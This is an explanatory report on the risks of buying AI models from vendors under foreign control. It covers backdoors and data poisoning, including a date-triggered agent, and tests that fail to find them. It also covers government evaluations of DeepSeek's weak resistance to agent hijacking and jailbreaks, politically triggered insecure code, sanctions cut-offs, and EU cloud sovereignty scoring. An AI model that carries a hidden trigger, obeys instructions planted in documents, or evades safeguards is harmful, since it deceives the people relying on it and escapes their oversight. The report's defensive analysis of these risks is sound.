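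Khilar showed that an attacker who knows the weight-comparison method can train a model to evade it without weakening the backdoor. Khilar also summarises mathematical proofs that, for certain kinds of network, an attacker can build a backdoor that no efficient test will find, even with access to all the weights. The proofs assume that the attacker sets the weights directly, so they are more relevant to a dishonest vendor than to an outsider who plants documents on the web.

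### Controls before and after a test

Data provenance, a record of where training data came from and who could change it, is the earliest defence against poisoning. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers should prefer trusted sources, give anonymous web text less weight and screen for poison. Screening is hard, they explain, because the poison is a tiny part of the whole and can look like ordinary prose. A buyer can only ask a developer about pretraining data, but it can control its own fine-tuning data. Spot checks of that data are unreliable. If 90 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, a random sample of 100 will contain none of them about 40 per cent of the time. A log of who wrote and edited each example would help an investigator begin tracing the poison.

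The buyer's own tests should vary plausible triggers, such as dates, languages, company names and file names. Setting the test computer's clock forward would have exposed the *SilentCall* agent, as long as the tester recorded its actions as well as its answers.

Those results apply only to the version the buyer tested. A self-hosting buyer can keep that version and use its hash to confirm that nobody has swapped the file. A hosted customer can ask for a named version that the vendor promises not to change, but has to take the vendor's word for it. Keeping the same version doesn't deactivate a backdoor already in it.

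Each update calls for a new test, because one round of fine-tuning can plant a backdoor in a clean model. The Pentagon cited a fear of poisoned updates when it excluded Claude. Bulut's work suggests a routine in which the buyer gets a written statement of what the update should change, runs the old and new versions on the same tasks, and investigates any security-related difference that the statement doesn't explain. The old version stays in service until that is done. Customers of a hosted model can make a rougher comparison by saving its answers to a fixed set of prompts and rerunning the prompts after each change. A backdoor present in both versions may produce no difference, so the comparison depends on the old version being clean.

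Restricting what a model can access works even when every test has missed the backdoor. Hu and colleagues regard this as the more practical defence because, whatever the trigger, the agent still has to carry out a harmful action. They recommend running agents in an isolated environment with only the permissions the job requires, and having a person approve risky commands. The agent in their experiment had to download a program from the attacker's server, so restricting connections to a list of approved addresses would have blocked the download. Such a list could also have prevented LiteLLM users' keys from being sent out.

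The model that summarises loan files at Corrib Bank needs to read only those files. Without internet access or permission to edit records, it couldn't send customer data abroad or change a balance. It could still leave a missed payment out of a summary whenever a certain company's name appeared. A loan officer would have to compare some summaries with the original files to catch the omission.

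## DeepSeek: foreign control of a service and of downloadable weights

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, China, that lets anyone download the weights of its models. Its R1 model came out in January 2025, and by that September downloads of DeepSeek models had grown nearly 1,000 per cent, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. On 20 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order banning the company's products from civilian federal agencies. The risk that the Chinese government's power over DeepSeek poses to users of its models ranges from small to serious, depending mainly on whose computers run the model.

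### Three ways to use a DeepSeek model

People use the name "DeepSeek" for the company, its models, its phone app and its API (the interface through which other programs reach the models), as CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) points out. A buyer can use the same model in three ways.

| | DeepSeek's own app or API | Weights run by a Western cloud company | Weights run by the buyer |
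|---|---|---|---|
| Can Chinese law reach the data? | Yes, through DeepSeek and its servers in China | Not through DeepSeek, though the cloud company may have its own operations in China | No, unless other software sends the data out |
| Can DeepSeek change or stop the model? | Yes | No, but the cloud company can | No |
| What stays in the weights? | Everything learned in training, behind any filters DeepSeek adds | Everything learned in training, behind any filters the cloud company adds | Everything learned in training, with safeguards the buyer can add or remove |

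Someone who types a customer's tax details into DeepSeek's app sends those details to China. DHS cites an analysis by the security firm NowSecure that found critical vulnerabilities in the iPhone version of the app, but these don't affect a company that only downloads the weights.

A buyer who uses a Western cloud company should check where it processes requests and whether it passes them to anyone else.

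Self-hosting removes DeepSeek's access but doesn't change what the model learned in training. The buyer also needs to be careful with any code in the download, because unlike the weights, it can open a network connection. If DeepSeek stopped publishing new versions, perhaps on its government's orders, the buyer could keep using the old one but would have to look elsewhere for a better model.

### What Chinese law allows

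China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they know about it. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security bodies collect data for national security or a criminal investigation. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that DHS refers to Chinese law more generally in its order. DHS says that DeepSeek's servers are in China, and that Chinese law gives the government's cyber and intelligence bodies wide authority to access a private company's infrastructure. It warns that prompts from federal employees could therefore yield intelligence about Americans or government programmes.

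The intelligence law requires the agencies to act lawfully and to protect the rights of individuals and organisations, and lawyers disagree about how much help the agencies can demand. These formal limits should do little to reassure a foreign customer, who would probably never learn of a request and could hardly rely on DeepSeek to fight one in court. Other governments, including allies of the buyer's government, can also compel their own companies to help.

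Under these laws, the Chinese government could obtain data from DeepSeek's service, though the laws aren't evidence that it has. That power is enough reason to avoid the service for confidential data, because the buyer can't take the data back later.

With downloaded weights, the law matters mainly before release. An agency could press DeepSeek to train something into a model, but once a buyer has the file, DeepSeek can't change it or retrieve the buyer's prompts, even if ordered to.

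### What regulators in Italy and South Korea found

In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called the answer completely insufficient and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The Garante was responding to DeepSeek's refusal to accept its authority, and did not claim that Chinese officials had read anyone's prompts.

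South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission got further because DeepSeek cooperated. In April 2025 the commission announced that DeepSeek had sent users' personal data to firms in China and the United States without their consent. DeepSeek had also sent the text of prompts, with information about users' devices, to Volcano Engine, a Beijing cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The commission judged the transfer of prompts unnecessary and told DeepSeek to delete what it had sent. DeepSeek had already stopped that transfer, and its app returned to South Korean app stores later that month.

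The South Korean finding is the stronger evidence because it describes what DeepSeek did with the data. It is evidence of an undisclosed transfer to private companies. The transfer was a privacy violation, and it gave the Chinese authorities one more company through which they could access the data. Neither regulator's finding applies to a bank running the weights on its own servers.

### The first American evaluation

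In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests AI models, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models: R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself instead of using the company's API, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The results therefore apply to buyers who host the models themselves, but don't cover how DeepSeek's service handles data.

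One set of CAISI's tests measured agent hijacking, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Agents using R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the instructions as those using leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login credentials. V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48 per cent of hijacking attempts, according to the full report as cited in Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

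This is a weak safeguard, and anyone can exploit it. A thief could hijack a loan-processing agent with a doctored application form, without help from the Chinese government. The weakness matters a great deal to a buyer whose agent reads strangers' documents, and self-hosting does not fix it. Tight limits on what the agent can do would help, as they do against a backdoor.

CAISI also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. This is another weak safeguard, but here the user misuses the model. The risk is greater for a company that offers a public chatbot than for one whose ten analysts use the model to summarise invoices.

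The third result comes closer to foreign influence. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Chinese rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", so a developer has a legal reason to train its models this way. The models could also have absorbed some of these narratives from censored Chinese websites. Either way, the bias is in the weights and affects anyone who uses the model to write a briefing on Taiwan. The result doesn't show that an official can direct the model's answers after release.

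Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so the government had an interest in the result. But because the weights are public, outsiders can check much of the work, which they could not do for a closed service. The evaluation also covered capability and price. One American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, which is relevant to procurement but has no bearing on control or compromise.

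### What later evaluations changed

CAISI's next evaluation, published in December 2025, found that the political bias of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, depended on the language of the question. The model agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. In Chinese, it was about as censored as R1-0528. A buyer who tests a model only in English could miss most of this.

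CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in 2026, about eight months behind the best American models. V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, so the earlier finding that DeepSeek was expensive no longer held. The evaluation gave no rates for hijacking, jailbreaks or state narratives, and a buyer shouldn't assume that R1-0528's figures still apply to V4 Pro.

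In August 2026 an article in Just Security argued that the United States should act directly against China's AI developers, partly because the safeguards on Chinese models are "consistently weak". The article describes a DeepSeek model that complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and scams. A month earlier, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had reported an exception from Z.ai, a Beijing company under the same laws as DeepSeek. CAISI selected the most effective of 31 public hijacking attacks for each model and delivered them through emails, calendar events and documents. None succeeded against GLM-5.2. It also resisted tailored attacks for longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as closed American ones.

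GLM-5.2 did worse in other tests. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused to help build working attacks on known software flaws when the request wasn't openly malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI adds that anyone who self-hosts an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, whichever country the model comes from.

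The most recent of these evaluations, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), reports that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop the model from attempting cyberattacks in testing. The model took over a small simulated company network in one of ten attempts. These results bear on the harm that a user of Kimi K3 could do to others, but they are not evidence that Moonshot or the Chinese government would attack the company running the model.

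### Politically sensitive words and insecure code

CrowdStrike, an American security firm, published the result that sounds most like sabotage. It asked R1 to complete 50 programming tasks and added a few irrelevant words to the instructions, such as who the code was for and where those people were based. It tested 121 combinations of these words, including one with none added, and ran every task five times with each. Another AI model rated how vulnerable the code was. In a sample of 85 answers that a person had also scored, it identified vulnerable code correctly 91 per cent of the time.

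R1 wrote insecure code in 19 per cent of cases when the prompt gave no added context, and in 27.2 per cent when it said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as a relative increase of almost 50 per cent, which amounts to about eight more insecure answers in every hundred.

Each combination produced 250 answers, so the comparison is between 68 insecure answers and about 48. Chance might well produce one gap that large among 120 combinations. The overall pattern is better evidence, because CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code with several of the added phrases, including mentions of the Uyghurs, Tibet and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. In a follow-up, R1 built a website for a Uyghur community group with an administration page that anyone could open. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws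 every time, while a football fan club's website had milder ones.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases. It sometimes wrote a full plan for the task in its reasoning, then refused in one line. CrowdStrike was running the raw weights with no outside filter, so the refusals must come from training and will occur whether the model runs in Texas or Hangzhou.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek set out to produce insecure code. It suggests that DeepSeek may have trained R1 to follow China's content rules, and that the model may have learned in the process to associate these groups with bad things. This could have made it behave worse in general when their names appeared, though CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to confirm the explanation. Other researchers have seen narrow training change a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks, an effect known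 as emergent misalignment.

That seems the better reading, because a saboteur would want flaws that work reliably and are hard to notice, whereas an open administration page is easy to spot and other attackers can use it too. If the explanation is right, a foreign government's rules did affect the product, but by accident and without a hidden order. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) compares the result with bias in Grok, the model from Elon Musk's American company xAI. Either way, the remedy is to review the code, which is needed to catch the 19 bad answers in every hundred regardless of the other eight.

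### Kaspersky and acting without proof

The US government had already faced a similar question about the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. In September 2017 DHS ordered civilian agencies to remove its products within months. DHS cited links between some Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence, Russian laws that could compel the company's help, and the deep access that antivirus software has to a computer. It did not publish proof that Kaspersky had misused that access, and the company denied any wrongdoing. Congress also passed a ban, which a federal appeals court upheld in 2018. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* traces the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), the law behind the DeepSeek order, to the DHS order on Kaspersky.

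The case for acting without proof is strong when a vendor has continuing access. Antivirus software reads nearly every file on a machine and takes daily updates from its maker. If a government ever ordered Kaspersky to misuse that access, the first clear evidence might appear after the files had been taken. The US rules on foreign ownership, control or influence similarly count a foreign interest's power even when it isn't being used. Replacing an antivirus product is also fairly cheap, so an agency would lose little if it were wrong about Kaspersky.

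DeepSeek's hosted service fits this precedent well because it receives every prompt, its operator can change it at any time, and other models can do most of the same work. Downloaded weights fit it poorly because DeepSeek has no continuing access to them. They could contain a backdoor planted before release, and tests for backdoors are still unreliable. An intelligence agency could reasonably refuse the weights because of this risk, but a museum that uses them offline to caption photographs would have little reason to.

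Critics of country-based bans reply that origin is a poor proxy for control. Such a ban can exclude a model that the vendor can no longer reach and miss a domestic company whose servers, engineers or parent are abroad. The title of Mondaq's article is an example, since the first supplier excluded under the act, the data-backup company Acronis, has its headquarters in Switzerland. Country of origin is still a useful reason to look closer. It is easy to check when the vendor discloses it, and the law of the vendor's home country matters for a hosted service. Origin is less informative about model weights that have been on the buyer's own disk for a year.

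### When the buyer can't see the origin

Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor, released a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026 without naming the model it was built on. Within days, according to press reports, a user found a reference to Kimi in the product's traffic. Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, another of Moonshot's open-weight models, and trained it further. A co-founder conceded the company should have said so at launch.

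The reports don't suggest that any customer's code went to China. Cursor obtained the model through an American hosting company, so its customers belong in the middle column of the table above. They inherited the effects of Moonshot's training, as altered by Cursor's own training. But a customer with a policy against Chinese models had no way to apply it, because the supplier register would have listed an American vendor, and a check of Cursor's ownership and server locations would have found no problem.

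A single model can also have mixed origins. DeepSeek made a smaller model by training Llama, from the American company Meta, on R1's answers. CrowdStrike tested this model and found much the same biases as in R1, often stronger. A vendor could truthfully describe a product built on it as "based on Llama", even though customers would still be exposed to those biases.

A buyer has to ask for this information because inspecting the finished product may not reveal it. A useful contract clause would require the vendor to name the base model and its version, any other model whose output it used in training, and the company that hosts the resulting model, and to give notice before any of these changes. Corrib Bank should ask the Dublin start-up first, because the bank doesn't know whose model processes its money-laundering alerts or where that model runs.

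### What the bans cover

By December 2026 several governments had restricted DeepSeek, but they had not all restricted the same thing.

| Measure | Whom it affects | The service | The weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian data protection order, January 2025 | DeepSeek, in its handling of data from people in Italy | Covered | Not covered |
| South Korean government restrictions, February 2025 | Users of government computers | Covered | A block on the service doesn't reach a local copy |
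| Czech government ban, July 2025 | Public bodies | Covered | Exempt when run locally with no contact with DeepSeek's servers |
| US law of December 2025 | Intelligence agencies' national security systems | Covered | Unclear: press reports refer only to DeepSeek's "use" |
| DHS order, published October 2026 | US civilian agencies, apart from their national security systems | Covered | Covered, including inside other companies' products |

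The Czech exemption fits the evidence most closely because the service and a local copy carry different risks. The South Korean restrictions also address the service. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) attributes them to worries about data collection and leaks.

DHS went further, telling agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to remove their products, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Most of its stated reasons concern data being sent to China, which doesn't happen with a self-hosted copy. The exception is a warning that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". That is a reason to test the models, and for some agencies to avoid them, but it isn't a finding that DeepSeek planted anything in them.

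The order does not rely on a separate American complaint that Chinese developers copied American models. In September 2026 three US agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of distillation, which here means training on vast numbers of answers from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies* (Gonzalez, 2026) notes that American firms have long made this accusation. If the accusation is true, American developers have a grievance, but customers running the weights face no additional risk.

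Products built on DeepSeek will be the hardest to remove. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes tracking them as a major challenge, and an agency can't remove a model that its supplier hasn't disclosed. The phrase "DeepSeek implementations" is also ambiguous. It plainly covers a help desk tool that runs R1, but it's unclear whether it covers an American model whose developer used some of R1's answers in training.

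An agency that can't do without such a product may ask for an exception within 60 days of the order's issue. DHS dated the order 24 July but didn't publish it until 20 October, and Bot Mutiny notes that the notice gives no rule for counting the days. The deadline is 19 December if the 60 days run from publication, but if they run from July, it passed on 22 September, four weeks before the order was published. DHS encourages agencies to monitor their network traffic, log activity and tighten controls on outgoing data until they finish removing the products. Private companies and individuals in the United States may still use both the service and the weights.

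## Microsoft, the International Criminal Court and Nayara Energy: suppliers bound by another government's sanctions

The Chinese government's power over DeepSeek matters to customers mainly because it could expose their data. A government, even one that isn't hostile to the customer's country, can also make a supplier stop serving a customer. It can do this through sanctions, which are legal bans on dealing with a named person, company or country. Sanctions bind every supplier within the sanctioning government's jurisdiction. In 2025 Microsoft was central to two such cases, one after American sanctions and one after European ones.

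### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), the tribunal in The Hague that tries people for war crimes. Sanctions on four of the court's judges followed in June. According to *US presidency* (Roberts, 2025), two had been involved in issuing arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister, and the other two had approved an investigation into alleged American war crimes in Afghanistan. Such sanctions generally forbid American companies to provide services to the person named.

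PBS News' *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (2025) reports that Khan had lost access to his email by mid-May. Court staff said Microsoft had cancelled his address and he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service, according to Africanews' *US sanctions on ICC prosecutor cripple tribunal's work* (2025), which carries the same Associated Press story. Microsoft strongly denied blocking the account. It said the court itself had moved Khan's email to Proton, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor*, which cites the news site DataNews. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later said the company had never suspended its services to the court as a whole.

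Both accounts say that Khan switched from Microsoft to Proton after the sanctions, but they disagree about who ended his use of Microsoft email. Microsoft may have cancelled his address, probably to comply with US law, or the court may have moved him first, presumably because it doubted that his Microsoft email would last. A buyer assessing Microsoft's reliability in January 2025 would not have foreseen either event.

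The sanctions also affected organisations they did not name. Contractors and non-governmental organisations cut back their work for the court because they feared becoming targets, according to current and former staff cited by Africanews. Suppliers have good reason to stop early, because serving a sanctioned person risks heavy penalties, while a customer cut off unnecessarily can usually only sue for breach of contract.

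In October 2025 the German press reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. Microsoft would then be unable to cut off the court's access to its documents. The court would still need to ask which governments have power over the company that hosts and maintains the new software.

### A refinery in India under European sanctions

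Nayara Energy runs a refinery at Vadinar in western India. It has about 8 per cent of the country's refining capacity and 7 per cent of its filling stations, according to S&P Global. The Russian oil company Rosneft is a major shareholder, and on 18 July 2025 the European Union included Nayara in new sanctions over the war in Ukraine. India had imposed no such sanctions. Microsoft still suspended Nayara's services, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025).

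Nayara announced on 28 July that it was suing Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. It said Microsoft was blocking its access to its own data and tools, although Nayara held "fully paid-up licences" (The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025)). Two days later, just before the hearing, Microsoft restored all services, including email, and the lawsuit ended (ThePrint's *Microsoft restores services to Nayara, lawsuit disposed of* (2025)). Microsoft said it was still talking to the EU about keeping the service going (Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025)).

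Microsoft restored Nayara's services before the hearing, so the case is poor evidence that an Indian court would order a supplier to defy European sanctions. *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (WorldECR, 2025) treats the outcome as a court victory, as does Nayara, but that reading seems too strong. The sanctions were still in force when Microsoft restored the email, which suggests that they left room for interpretation and that Microsoft had at first read them broadly. Nayara had complained of this, calling the suspension Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the rules.

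The suspension probably did little lasting damage. Nayara cut production that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing attributes the cut to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. Nayara reported no disruption to its business once the services returned.

The Nayara case is harder to foresee than the ICC's, because the vendor was American, the customer Indian and the sanctions European. A buyer who checked only Microsoft's home country would have missed the risk. EU sanctions apply to business done in the EU by companies of any nationality, and Microsoft does a lot of business there. The buyer's ownership also matters. Nayara was sanctioned because of its owners, and some AI vendors refuse customers because of who owns them, even without a government order.

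### The same power applied to AI models

Khan and Nayara lost general cloud services such as email and stored documents, but a supplier can cut off a hosted AI model in the same way, by disabling the customer's account or access key. A model may also be harder to replace than a mailbox. Any email provider can exchange messages with any other, but a different model gives different answers to the same prompts, so someone has to test it before staff can rely on it.

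The US order of 12 June 2026 against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 turned this exposure into a loss of service. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls it the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model (one of the most capable available). The order targeted a product, whereas the earlier sanctions had targeted particular customers, Khan and Nayara. Rosneft's shareholding gave Nayara some warning that it might become a target, but a furniture maker in Bavaria had no reason to expect to lose Fable 5.

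The order came three days after the models' release. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says it tested weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and they found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but even if it is right, a customer could not have used the argument to keep its access, because the order took effect immediately and the letter gave no details of the concern.

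Under US export rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export. A company in Ohio with one French programmer would therefore have had a compliance problem even if Anthropic had managed to block only users abroad. Greenberg Traurig warns that companies may also use a restricted model indirectly, through a sales platform or coding tool that calls it. It advises checking model names, automatic upgrades, fallback settings and staff logins for such connections.

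The European Commission objected within two days that the controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Nationality nevertheless affected who got access back first. In late June, only American organisations regained access to Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is meant for cyber defence. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its other partners, including foreign ones. Users worldwide got Fable 5 back on 1 July, after 19 days.

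When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. Opus 4.8 answers the requests that the filter blocks. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, reports that in exchange for the end of the licence requirement, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious use, to find and fix security problems, and to contribute to standards for later models. A European customer therefore lost the service for nearly three weeks and then received a product changed under pressure from the US government.

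According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A European buyer whose exit plan was to switch from Anthropic's newest model to OpenAI's would have faced restrictions from the same government on both. An older American model could still have served as a substitute, as Opus 4.8 did for many customers.

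### Disclosing data and ending a service

A foreign government can order a supplier to hand over data or to stop serving a customer. Buyers often adopt controls against forced disclosure and assume that these also help against a loss of service.

The best-known American disclosure law is the CLOUD Act of 2018. Congress passed it while Microsoft was fighting a US warrant for emails stored in Ireland. Under the act, investigators with a warrant or another valid legal order can require a provider subject to US jurisdiction to produce data it holds or controls, even if the data is abroad. In limited circumstances, the provider can ask a court to cancel the order because it conflicts with foreign law. The Next Web's *EU awards its €180 million sovereign cloud contract to four European providers* (2026) points out that the act covers data held by an American company's European subsidiaries. The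 act does not let the government read every customer's files at will, and the government did not use it to stop Fable 5.

Suppose Corrib Bank, the fictional Irish lender whose customer-service staff use an American model on an American cloud, asks the cloud company to keep everything in Dublin. This may make it easier for the bank to meet European privacy rules, but an American court can still order the parent company to produce stored prompts, and the parent can close the account from Seattle as easily as from Dublin. Local storage would protect the data from American disclosure orders only if the company holding it were beyond the reach of American courts.

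Encryption keys that only the bank holds protect an archive much better, because the cloud company could hand over only encrypted text. They do little for prompts, which a hosted model has to process unencrypted. They don't help against an order to end the service, because the bank would be locked out of the account that holds its files. Nayara complained of losing access to its data, and no encryption key would have restored that access.

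| Measure | If a foreign government orders disclosure | If it orders the service to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Data stored in the buyer's country | Helps only if the foreign government has no power over the company holding it | Almost no help |
| Encryption keys held only by the buyer | Strong for archives, weak for a hosted model's prompts | No help |
| Short retention of prompts and answers | Leaves the supplier less to hand over | No help |
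| A local company running foreign technology | Strong if the foreign developer has no access to the data | The service may continue without updates |
| A separate backup with another company | No help, and one more company holds the data | Saves the data but not the service |
| A model on the buyer's own computers | Strong | Strong for the version the buyer already has |

The supplier sometimes decides how long it keeps prompts. Anthropic required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it could study attempts to bypass the safeguards. This is a reasonable security measure, but it also means a court could demand the data during those 30 days.

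### How the European Commission scores a cloud supplier

The most detailed public attempt to measure these risks is the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework*, published in October 2025 for a tender to supply cloud services to EU institutions. "Sovereignty" here means freedom from control by governments and companies outside the EU. The framework separates the two kinds of order quite well. It puts customer-held keys and the location of data under one objective, exposure to foreign law under another, and a supplier's ability to keep running after a request to "cease or suspend the service" under a third.

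The Commission assesses each bidder in two ways. It gives the bidder an assurance level, called a SEAL, for each of eight objectives:

- SEAL-0: parties outside the EU have exclusive control, under foreign law.
- SEAL-1: EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce in practice.
- SEAL-2: EU law is enforceable, but the service still depends on outsiders in important ways.
- SEAL-3: outsiders have only marginal control.
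- SEAL-4: the EU has complete control, with no critical dependence on anyone else.

The Commission also calculates a sovereignty score from the bidder's answers to more than 40 questions. For each objective, it divides the bidder's marks by the maximum available and multiplies the result by a fixed weight. The score is the sum of the eight results:

Sovereignty score = Σ (marks obtained ÷ maximum marks) × weight

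Two invented bidders show how this works. Alder Cloud is the European arm of an American company, with local staff, excellent documentation and heavy investment in the EU. Birch Cloud is a smaller company owned and run by Europeans. For simplicity, each objective below is worth up to 10 marks.

| Objective | Main concern | Weight (%) | Alder: marks | Alder: points | Birch: marks | Birch: points |
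|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Ownership, investment, resistance to a shutdown request | 15 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| Legal and jurisdictional | Exposure to foreign law | 10 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Data and AI | Keys, data location, control of AI models | 10 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Operational | Ability of EU staff to run the service alone | 15 | 9 | 13.5 | 7 | 10.5 |
| Supply chain | Origin of hardware and software | 20 | 7 | 14 | 6 | 12 |
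| Technology | Open standards and source code | 15 | 8 | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| Security and compliance | Certificates, monitoring, audits | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Environmental | Energy and materials | 5 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **100** | | **73.5** | | **69.5** |

Alder wins by four points, although its American parent could receive a disclosure or shutdown order at any time. Jurisdiction carries only 10 per cent of the weight, so a bidder that fails it completely loses only 10 points. Alder more than makes up for its low mark there with good documentation and certificates.

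Giving jurisdiction a higher weight would reverse this result without solving the problem. At 20 per cent, with the other weights reduced in proportion, Birch would win by about 72 to 66. But a bidder with no marks for jurisdiction and full marks on everything else would still score 80.

The European Commission deals with this by rejecting any bid that falls below the required SEAL on an objective, and using the score only to compare the bids that remain. A bidder's overall SEAL is the lowest it gets on any objective, according to the implementation guidance for its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework*, published in June 2026. If Alder's exposure to American law earns it SEAL-1, a tender with a minimum of SEAL-2 excludes it whatever its score. Birch stays in the competition if it reaches SEAL-2 on every objective.

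CISPE, a trade association of European cloud providers whose members would gain from stricter rules, criticized the score soon after the framework appeared. CISPE's *No Such Thing as "75% Sovereign"* (2025) compares sovereignty to organic food, which cannot be three-quarters organic, and objects that foreign companies could offset foreign ownership by investing in Europe. CISPE is right about the score on its own, as Alder's total illustrates, but the minimum levels address much of the complaint. The Commission says jurisdiction has a low weight because there are safeguards elsewhere in the tender.

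The guidance describes SEAL-2 as full control of data, including encryption, but with some remaining exposure to export controls. If the foreign developer withdrew, the service would continue without updates or security patches. SEAL-3 requires a complete guarantee of continuity. A buyer who mainly fears disclosure could reasonably set the minimum at SEAL-2, but one who fears a cut-off like Nayara's should set it at SEAL-3.

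Only SEAL-4 includes protection of international institutions from export controls, so it is the level that would interest a body like the ICC. The Commission concedes that SEAL-4 is not a practical standard today, because Europe depends on foreign suppliers for chips and other hardware. It also found that checking bidders' own declarations took a lot of work.

### What sovereignty rules cost

Critics object that rules of this kind make buyers accept worse products. American companies take about 70 per cent of cloud infrastructure revenue in Europe and European ones about 15 per cent, according to Synergy Research figures cited by The Next Web. A larger company can spread the cost of security staff, specialised chips and new features over many more customers. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* warns that strict certification could push institutions towards suppliers that cannot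 handle serious AI work. The harm from a weak supplier may also be more likely than the harm the rules are meant to prevent. For example, a hospital that moves to a less secure cloud to avoid a hypothetical American order could lose its records to criminals.

The Commission's reply rests on the result of its own tender, which it announced in April 2026. The contracts are worth up to €180 million over six years, and the minimum was SEAL-2. As the European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026) reports, four groups won:

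| Winner | Technology | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Post Telecom, with OVHcloud and CleverCloud | Their own | SEAL-3 |
| STACKIT, part of the German retailer Schwarz Group | Its own | SEAL-3 |
| Scaleway, part of the French telecoms group Iliad | Its own | SEAL-3 |
| Proximus, with S3NS, Clarence and Mistral | Google Cloud technology, run only by EU companies | SEAL-2 |

The Commission says all four suppliers offered high technical quality and earned strong security ratings. By choosing four, it avoided the common mistake of replacing dependence on a foreign company with dependence on a single domestic one.

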